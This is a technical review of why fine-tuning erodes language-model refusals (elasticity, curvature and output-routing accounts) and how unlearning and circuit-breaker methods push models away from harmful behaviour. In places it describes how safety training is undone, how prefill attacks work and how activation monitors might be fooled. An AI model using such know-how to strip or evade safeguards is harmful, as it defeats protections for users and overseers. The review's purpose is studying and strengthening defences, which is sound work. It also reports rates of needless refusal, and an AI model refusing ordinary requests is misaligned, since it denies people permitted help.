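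The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, so they hardly conflicted. But in every layer, the refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading training had, partly because it used about 29 times as many examples. Some merging methods favour large changes by design. Plain averaging halves both changes, which may leave the refusal change large enough to produce refusals but the grading change too small to produce grades.

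Size may not fully explain the result. When the researchers gave both copies 9,000 examples, plain averaging still reduced grading accuracy to 10.5%, and refusals fell to 58.8%. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so the merged models must often have given no valid grade. They may have lost the answer format, or refused to answer, while still recognising harm internally. The study covers only one billion-weight model, one pair of skills and averaging in equal shares. A different ratio might have preserved both skills.

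In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three aligned models, adding either mathematical skill or a fine-tune that removes refusals. The choice of merging method made little difference. Adding mathematical skill left the two strongly aligned models about as safe as before on a fixed list of harmful prompts but made the weakly aligned one less safe. Removing refusals made all three less safe.

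Good results on the fixed list of prompts did not predict resistance to an attacker who keeps adjusting the prompt. Some merged models that looked safe failed under such attacks, while others with similar scores resisted them. The models that failed had often inherited the weakness from the aligned model. Averaging towards an aligned checkpoint can therefore restore its refusals along with any weaknesses they had, and a developer who tests only with fixed prompts would see only the refusals. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends judging merged models on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty together, with confidence intervals, because benchmark scores vary enough to make one method look better than another by chance.

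## Why later fine-tuning undoes safety training

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can make it answer requests it used to refuse. The size of this effect depends on the model and the data. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same recipe on two harmless datasets. The model still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, which contains general instructions and answers.

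Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. According to the elasticity account, the model drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour. According to the curvature account, the path of fine-tuning curves into the few directions in weight space that refusals depend on. According to the output-routing account, the model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but its last layers stop converting that representation into refusals. Only the elasticity account predicts a return to an earlier state, so it matters which account is right when deciding whether to push a model away from its old checkpoint.

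### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The usual training loss is the average of these lengths, up to a constant factor, so training a model amounts to finding a short code for its data.

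They then treat everything the model has learned from as one archive. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ the later fine-tuning data, and let $p_i(y)$ be the frequency of text $y$ in dataset $i$. The best code for all three uses the weighted average

$$p(y)=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i(y)}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

The largest dataset dominates this average, so a compressor that has to save space overall will favour the pretraining data. Their theorem shows that when a small $D_3$ is added to the archive, the compression rate of the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as that of the pretraining data, where $k$ is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset is a stiffer spring and so stretches less under the same force.

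However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, while real training uses the datasets one after another. Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000 relevant examples for every refusal example, and 99% of those 1,000 comply. A model fitted to the mixture would refuse about 1.1% of the time, so the theorem starts from a model that alignment has hardly changed. A real aligned model almost always refuses, because refusal training came last and was not mixed with pretraining data.

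It is also unclear whether the result shows compression improving or worsening. Ji and colleagues define the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length, and under their theorem this rate rises for both datasets. By that definition a rise means better compression, but they interpret it as worse. They name a different assumption as the main theoretical limitation, that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution.

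The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. One experiment tests *resistance*, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. Ji and colleagues split each of three fine-tuning datasets into thirds, saved a copy of the model after each third and had every copy answer new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward alignment) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (inverse alignment). The loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and on the safety data it was below 0.01 in six of nine comparisons.

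Lower loss on the way back need not mean that the old behaviour attracts the model. When a model $q$ trains on answers sampled from a model $p$, its expected loss is

$$H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the answers are. Training can shrink the second term but not the first. Suppose the earlier copy gives two possible answers with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the later copy gives them with 0.8 and 0.2. Training the later copy on the earlier one's answers starts at a loss of about 0.29 and can reach 0.20. The opposite direction starts at 0.64 and cannot go below 0.50. The way back looks easier only because the earlier copy is more predictable, and the result would flip if the copies had come in the opposite order.

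A fairer test would count how many examples each copy needs to come within the same KL divergence of the other. It should also include the pretrained model, because all the copies in this experiment came from a single fine-tuning run, and even the earliest had already been through a third of it.

The other experiment tests *rebound*, the faster loss of alignment in models that have had more alignment training. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster at first. The decline then slowed, and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer safe answers. Larger models and models with more pretraining showed a steeper initial drop.

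A return to the pretrained model explains only part of this pattern. If every model were returning to the same state, their scores should converge without crossing. The second round of training also taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the result doesn't show what training on harmless data would do. The amount of pretraining may matter simply because models with more of it learn any new behaviour faster.

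Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the rebound still appeared. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* explains rebound in both directions without mentioning the pretraining corpus. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probabilities of the model's current answers and raises those of the answers in the data. The correction is therefore largest where the model's own answers are most concentrated. In the simplest case, in which training on one answer has no side effects on others, the rebound force is

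$$-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi^+_i)^2+\pi^-\sum_j(\tilde\pi^-_j)^2.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of aligned and misaligned answers, and $\tilde\pi^+_i$ and $\tilde\pi^-_j$ are the shares of each possible next token within the two groups. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and always opens with the same word, while its compliant answers are spread evenly over ten openings. The force is $-0.9+0.01=-0.89$. If the refusals were also spread evenly over ten openings, it would be only $-0.08$. Refusals tend to sound alike, which could make them easy for later fine-tuning to undo. In the paper's experiments, safety training on less varied data was followed by a stronger rebound.

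Elasticity also does not easily explain the difference between GSM8K and Alpaca. The same model, with the same pretraining corpus, kept its refusals after fine-tuning on one dataset and lost half of them after fine-tuning on the other. Any pull from pretraining must therefore depend heavily on the content of the new data, which the ratio of dataset sizes doesn't measure.

### Curvature

A model has billions of weights, but its refusals seem to depend on relatively few directions in weight space, so a random change to the weights should do little harm. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion matter, they receive on average about one eight-millionth of the squared length of a random step. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that fine-tuning on harmless data still causes so much damage because its path through weight space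 curves.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. Near the aligned checkpoint $\theta^*$, the loss of safety after a change $\Delta\theta$ is approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the full Fisher information matrix on safety data. This is the same quadratic that EWC simplifies, used here to predict damage instead of to prevent it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and let $P$ project onto the $d$ directions to which safety is most sensitive. Springer and colleagues assume three conditions:

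- *Low-rank sensitivity*: the top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- *Initial orthogonality*: at the start, the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
- *Curvature coupling*: as the model moves, the gradient turns towards those directions, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\|\ge\gamma$.

If training follows the gradient smoothly for a time $t$, the weights move by

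$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

The first term is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, but the second is not, so movement along them grows as $t^2$. Safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as $t^4$.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $a$ be a weight that doesn't affect refusals and $s$ one that does, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-a-as$. The gradient with respect to $s$ is zero at the start, so training at first changes only $a$. As $a$ grows, raising $s$ begins to lower the loss too. After time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $t^2/2$. If the Fisher value of $s$ is 100, the safety loss is about 0.00125 at $t=0.1$ and 0.02 at $t=0.2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by sixteen, which could explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly.

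The same example shows why a one-time defence may not last. A developer who checked the gradient only at the aligned checkpoint would find nothing to remove. Springer and colleagues argue that methods that keep updates out of the sensitive directions need to recompute those directions throughout training.

The proof of the $t^4$ law has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss is a term of order $t^4$ minus an error of order $t^3$, and for small $t$ the error can be larger than the main term. With all constants equal to one and $t=0.01$, the main term is $10^{-8}$ and the error is $10^{-6}$, so the bound is negative and doesn't rule out zero damage. The law holds in the two-weight model because that model's safety loss is exactly quadratic, unlike a real model's.

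The main argument also assumes that the aligned checkpoint already gives exactly the ideal answers, although an appendix relaxes this. It treats training as a smooth flow, while real optimizers take finite steps and rescale the gradient. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only when the curvature coupling exists. They did not measure this coupling because calculating the necessary second derivatives would take too much computing power.

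They did test the Fisher matrix $F$ and a score for overlap with it. A few eigenvalues dominated the matrix computed from 100 safe answers. This is partly automatic, since a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed the score, $\Delta W^\top F\,\Delta W$, for each completed weight change $\Delta W$. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more harm, though this did not hold for a subset of Alpaca chosen for its tendency to break refusals. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm.

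These results do not test how damage grows over time, so the $t^4$ law remains a prediction. Fine-tuning also did not always cause damage. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42 but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama scored 1.10 after training on the same problems, no worse than before. The curvature account allows for such differences because coupling varies with the task and the model, but it cannot yet predict them.

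### Output routing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the model's output. Pretraining gives the model an internal representation of harmful content, and alignment training teaches the model to route that representation to a refusal. Later fine-tuning disrupts the route but leaves the representation largely intact.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both of which already had safety training. Two further versions of each model were trained, one on 256 additional refusals and the other on about 10,000. Every version was then fine-tuned on harmless Alpaca examples. The results for Llama with full fine-tuning are below, where general knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

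| Starting checkpoint | Harmful compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | General knowledge: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| With 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Qwen complied with between 63.6% and 72.4% of harmful requests, while its general knowledge score fell by only three to five points. Safety collapsed similarly with a different harmless dataset and in a version aligned with DPO. Even examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with refusal training raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests above 50%, so a few unusual examples in the harmless data cannot be the whole cause.

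Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general abilities as mild. That description is reasonable for Qwen, but Llama's general knowledge score fell 14 to 16 points after 100 examples and was close to chance after 5,000. The training seems to have damaged Llama broadly, and its refusals most of all.

To find where the change occurred, they used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals to estimate a separate Fisher matrix for each part of each layer, and called the matrix's largest eigenvalue its sharpness. After harmless fine-tuning of the version with 10,000 refusals, safety sharpness rose 11.2-fold in an output matrix of the last layer and continued to fall in the middle layers. Sharpness measured on science questions, a comparison task, rose only about 1.2-fold in the last layer.

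They also treated the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the final one and converted it into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This is the main evidence that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning.

In a further experiment, researchers copied internal states between the aligned and fine-tuned models. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer state at the start of its answer with the aligned model's restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. This is little evidence of where in the network the change took place, because only a rescaling and a conversion into token scores come after that state, so copying it almost always copies the next word too. Copying earlier states is more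 informative, and its effect was weaker and grew with depth.

The refusal signal may not survive fine-tuning in every model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured it in models that accept speech as well as text. Fine-tuning on text transcripts preserved the signal in the late layers of one model but suppressed it in another, Qwen2.5-Omni. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on audio cut the signal in one late layer from about 310 to about 37.

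### Flat or sharp?

The curvature and routing accounts appear to conflict on what alignment does to a model. Springer and colleagues assume that refusals are concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, but Guo and colleagues find that extra refusal training flattened the safety geometry, reducing sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers.

The two agree on how the curvature is distributed. Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science questions, so safety depends on fewer directions than science questions do. They differ on how large the curvature is at the aligned checkpoint. In the main form of the $t^4$ law, safety loss is proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, $\gamma$ is the coupling and $t$ is training time. If $\lambda$ falls a hundredfold and $\gamma$ stays the same,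 the same damage takes only about 3.2 times as long.

The flattening may also come from how Guo and colleagues estimate the Fisher matrix. The true matrix averages over the answers the model would give, while their estimate uses fixed refusals. In the earlier example of a model with a single weight $w$ that refuses with probability $r=\sigma(w)$, the true Fisher value is $r(1-r)$, but the estimate is $(1-r)^2$, which mostly measures how far the model is from always refusing. If training raises $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99, the true value falls about ninefold and the estimate falls a hundredfold. If $r$ then slips to about 0.967, the estimate rises 11.2-fold. The measured flattening and resharpening could thus result from gaining and losing refusals rather than cause them. The one-weight model can't explain why only the late layers became sharper, so the location of the change is probably the more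 useful finding.

If sharpness caused the collapse, training methods that favor flat regions should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tried one, ASAM. After 100 examples, it lowered harmful compliance from 85.7% to 77.6% in the Llama version with 256 refusals, and from 72.4% to 18.7% in the corresponding Qwen version. LoRA did better on both, at 24.5% and 0.1%, but it restricts the whole weight change, so its success is weak evidence about sharpness in particular. LoRA's protection also weakened with more data, and after 5,000 examples harmful compliance in those two versions reached 58.8% and 21.2%.

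Flatness at the aligned checkpoint doesn't rule out a steep drop nearby, as in the one-weight model. Earlier work found a similar shape in real models, where refusals hold inside a "safety basin" and collapse outside it. If that shape is typical, the quadratic in the curvature account has the same weakness as EWC's and won't capture the collapse it was meant to explain.

### Quick recovery of refusals

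Refusals can return as fast as they disappeared. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had undone their models' safety training, Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to zero by training on ten refusals. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough. Training on refusals did little further harm to most abilities, though one Llama version lost more than ten points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

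Starting the model's answer with an apology also restored many refusals without any training. This reduced harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. A fixed apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, but it might make the model refuse anything, so the test would be more convincing if it also included harmless requests.

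Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals with a single example. They first fine-tuned several aligned models on 100 harmful questions and answers, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal that an algorithm had selected. Attack success changed as follows:

| Model | Aligned | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
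| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Results after harmless fine-tuning were similar, and the models kept nearly all they had learned from it. Mistral and Qwen ended slightly below their own starting rates rather than at zero, as one would expect if the example had reactivated each model's old refusals. If it had taught them to refuse everything, all three would probably have ended near zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed of the recovery to the safety gradient occupying only a few directions, and they find that the main ones point almost opposite to the gradient from harmful data.

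This evidence resembles a relearning test with the roles reversed, and it needs the same kind of baseline. The most useful one would be a model that had never learned to refuse, trained on the same ten refusals. *Alignment Dynamics* comes close by comparing a model's second round of alignment with its first. The second round was faster in tests on safety, emergent misalignment and review sentiment, even after intervening training had weakened the original behaviour.

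*HyperSafe* (2026) adds evidence that a fine-tuned model's activations still contain enough information to support refusals. The method uses those activations to generate a small additional network for each fine-tuned model, without changing the model's own weights. The rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks changed by no more than 1% on average.

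### Return or damage

Elasticity implies that a model returns to its pretrained state, which is not always the checkpoint from just before the intervention. In Guo's experiment, the checkpoint from just before the extra refusal training was the Instruct model, which complied with 6.2% of harmful requests. The version trained on 256 extra refusals ended up complying with 85.7%, so if it was returning to an earlier state, it went well past the Instruct model. On both Llama and Qwen, the version trained on 10,000 refusals lost less safety than the one trained on 256. Rebound would suggest that more refusal training leads to a greater loss, although Ji and colleagues tested rebound with harmful data.

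Results on other benchmarks look more like a return to the Instruct model's original behaviour. On StrongReject, the Instruct model refused 44.8% of harmful requests, the version trained with 10,000 refusals refused 90.5%, and harmless fine-tuning brought that down to 47.0%. On WildChat, safety scores rose from 16.0 to 64.2, then fell to 27.0. Models with similar scores can still answer individual prompts differently, so showing that the old behaviour had returned would require a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

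Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each one produced in the aligned model. They then measured the KL divergence of the fine-tuned models from both the pretrained and the aligned versions.

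| Model and examples | KL from pretrained | KL from aligned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

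Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and did the most damage to refusals. This fits elasticity and is the best evidence that harmless training moves a model back toward its pretrained version. But Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version in every case, even when its attack success rate was almost five times the original 3.2%. It lost refusals without becoming much like the pretrained model overall.

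Some of the movement towards the pretrained model may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, which clash with an aligned model's long-winded style. Learning to answer briefly could bring a model's outputs closer to the pretrained version's without restoring any harmful behaviour. They also found that, in the last layer, the gradients of these examples pointed towards the pretrained checkpoint only slightly more than those of examples with moderate gradients, and that there was no difference in the middle layers.

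The curvature account gives no reason to expect a return to the old checkpoint, which plays no part in the theory. Its safety loss is quadratic, so equal steps in opposite directions do the same damage. The routing account implies that fine-tuning damages a thin layer of behaviour near the output. Alignment never removed the model's ability to comply with harmful requests, so breaking this layer exposes that ability again, and on harmful prompts the result can look just like a return to pretraining.

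Behaviour unrelated to refusals can help distinguish reversion to the pretrained model from damaged routing. A model that had reverted would also continue prompts instead of answering them, while one with damaged routing would still act as an assistant but no longer refuse. Llama stays close to its aligned version, and refusals recover quickly. Both findings favour damaged routing as the main explanation, at least for short runs on harmless data, with a smaller and less consistent drift towards the pretrained model.

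## Training a model to differ from its reference

Developers may want to remove a model's ability to explain how to make a nerve agent without making its English or arithmetic worse. To do this, they need a model that differs from the old checkpoint on some prompts and matches it on the rest. They usually divide their data into a *forget set*, which contains the material to remove, and a *retain set*, on which performance should stay the same. Training can then push the model away from the old checkpoint on the forget set and pull it toward that checkpoint on the retain set.

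### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training makes the answers in the data more likely, and gradient ascent makes those in the forget set less likely by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving. A network gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient of $\ln p$ with respect to a token's own score is $1-p$. That gradient is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 at a probability of 0.001. Because those answers share weights with everything else the model does, the damage spreads to its other behavior.

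*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers on each. They first trained a Llama 2 model on all the authors, then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a test for differences between the two models' outputs, and they counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

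When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. Adding ordinary training on the retain set did not prevent this. Stopping early would help, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern. In the 5% task, plain gradient ascent soon reduced the model's general score to zero and its answers to gibberish.

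### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the same direction of push and makes it fade. The derivation starts from the DPO loss, which compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. A forget set supplies only rejected answers, so Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred answer's term. That leaves $-\ln\sigma(-\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, which equals $\ln(1+(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta)$. With a constant in front, the loss is

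$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

It can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of $L_{\text{GA}}$ with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the weight is 1 when training begins, because the model still matches the reference, so the first update is exactly that of gradient ascent. When the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, the weight is $0.2/1.1\approx0.18$. At a hundredth, the weight is about 0.02, and the push on the model has almost disappeared.

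With a smaller $\beta$, the weight fades later. At $\beta=0.1$ it is still 0.89 when the answer's probability is a tenth of the reference's, and it reaches 0.18 only when the answer is ten billion times less likely than under the reference. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, halving each token's probability in a 33-token answer lowers the total by about that much. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

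Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. If all the constants were one, 10,000 steps would move the model by 10,000 under gradient ascent and by about 9 under NPO.

NPO also did better on TOFU. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving the model's other abilities. After some tuning, it passed the same threshold with 90% of the authors to forget. Raising the weight on the retain set from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that training on the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers,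 much as the comparison model does. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse again.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence from the reference on the forget set. It rose sharply under gradient ascent and levelled off under NPO. A model never trained on text about an author still answers in ordinary English, so an unlearned model should be only moderately far from the reference. They therefore advise against maximising this divergence, as some earlier work had done.

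*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) analysed the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent. It found that NPO removes the unwanted material more weakly but does less harm to the rest of the model.

### Removing the reference from the loss

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that the NPO weight depends on how likely an answer was under the reference model, when what matters is how likely it is now. Suppose the current model gives two unwanted answers a probability of 0.09 each, while the reference gave the first 0.9 and the second 0.09. At $\beta=1$ the weights are 0.18 and 1, so training pushes the second answer five and a half times as hard. But the model had memorised the first answer well, and that answer could easily need more work.

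A second complaint is that NPO gives longer answers more influence at the start of training, when every weight is close to 1 and the fading has almost no effect. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 50-token answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 5-token one. When the TOFU forget set was split by length, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half.

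Simply deleting the reference's probability from the weight would leave it at 2 for every example, which is gradient ascent again. Their method, SimNPO, instead uses the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\big(1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\big)\Big],\qquad w'=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

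The full version has an optional margin, which they normally set to zero. $\pi_\theta^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If it is 0.1 and $\beta=1$, the first factor is 0.18, the same number as before. In effect, SimNPO measures how far this mean has fallen below 1, while NPO measures how far the answer's probability has fallen below the probability the old checkpoint assigned to it.

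On TOFU with 5% of the authors to forget, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and a general score of 0.58, against 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. The original model's general score was 0.62. I would not read much into the difference in forget quality, which is a p-value, because both values mean that the test found no difference from the comparison model. The gap is more convincing on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. On the books task, the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 67.0 to 23.7 with NPO and to 48.3 with SimNPO, and both methods removed all verbatim recall of the forget set.

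However, the reference also limited how far the model drifted. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO, which has no reference, often drifted far from the original model and lost much of their general ability, even with a loss on the retain set. The two papers report different amounts of harm from SimNPO, possibly because they used different data and settings. A developer could get the benefits of both dropping and keeping the reference by leaving it out of the forget loss and adding a KL penalty towards it on the retain set.

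### Pushing and pulling with one checkpoint

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, combined the two forces for image classifiers in a method called SCRUB. A copy of the original model, the student, trains against the frozen original, the teacher. If $d(x)$ is the KL divergence between their predictions for image $x$, with the teacher first, the loss is

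$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[d(x)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[d(x)],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. The signs make the teacher an attractor on one set and a repeller on the other.

Like the gradient ascent loss, the repelling term has the flaw of growing without limit. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.01, with the rest on one other label, the divergence is 4.50, close to the gradient ascent loss of 4.61. To manage this, SCRUB alternates one pass over the forget set with one over the retain set, because optimising everything together made the loss oscillate. It then adds extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage. Training stops once errors on the forget set have risen without harming performance on the retain set.

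The method worked well for removing the effect of labelling mistakes. The researchers swapped the labels of 100 training images from two classes and used those images as the forget set. A measure of confusion between the two classes on new images fell from 92.0 to 19.7, close to the 18.3 of a model trained without the mislabelled images.

When the aim is privacy, moving a model too far from its reference can defeat the purpose. If the model does unusually badly on someone's deleted photographs, an attacker can infer that it once trained on them. In one test, an attacker told forgotten images from unseen ones with 65% accuracy before unlearning and 78% after SCRUB, where guessing gives 50%. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore save a checkpoint after every pass and measure the final model's error on new images similar to the forgotten ones. They then return to the checkpoint whose error on the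 forget set is closest to that error. This lowered the attacker's accuracy to 59%, compared with 54% for a retrained model.

Circuit breakers apply the same division to a language model's activations. The aim, as Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is to derail a harmful answer while the model is writing it, whatever trick led the model to start. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations in a chosen layer and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. The two losses are

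$$L_{\text{harm}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x),h(x))\big),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\|h_0(x)-h(x)\|_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation for a harmful text is $(3,4)$ and training turns it to $(4,-3)$, the cosine is 0 and the loss stops pushing the activation away from the original. SCRUB needs a schedule to avoid pushing too far, but this loss has a built-in limit. The weight on the harmful data starts at its maximum and falls to half of that during training, while the weight on the retain set rises from zero to the same value.

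A model that refuses harmful requests won't have the activations that go with answering them, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. They also put refusals in the retain set. Leaving those out made the model more robust but less capable.

An earlier method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), moves the model's activations on dangerous text towards a fixed random vector with a large norm, and keeps its activations on other text near the original model's. Circuit breakers instead push activations on dangerous text away from the original model's. RMU's strength needs careful tuning, and when Zou and colleagues tried a version of its loss for circuit breaking, training failed to converge.

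"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested the method in ten settings, from plain harmful requests to attacks on the model's activations. Average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model. When an attacker wrote the first words of a harmful answer for Llama, success fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. The main side effect was needless refusal, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% of ordinary user requests for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

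Protection also depends on what the harmful data cover. Models trained on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, resisted other kinds of harm less well than models trained on a broad category of illegal activities. Much of the benefit may be available without a repeller. When a small classifier monitored the original Llama's activations and stopped harmful answers, attacks in five of the tests succeeded 6.8% of the time on average, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers at the same rate of needless refusal. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier, and one who did might fool it more easily.

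### Subtracting a bad behaviour

Developers can also push a model away from a behaviour with arithmetic on its weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a *task vector* as the change in weights that fine-tuning on a task produces, $\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$. To remove a behaviour, they first train a copy of the model to show more of it and then move the original the opposite way:

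$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a weight that goes from 2.0 to 2.3 in the badly behaved copy ends at 1.7 in the new model. The badly behaved copy is the repeller, a checkpoint made for this purpose and not meant to be deployed. The method assumes that if a small step in one direction makes a behaviour more common, the opposite step makes it less common.

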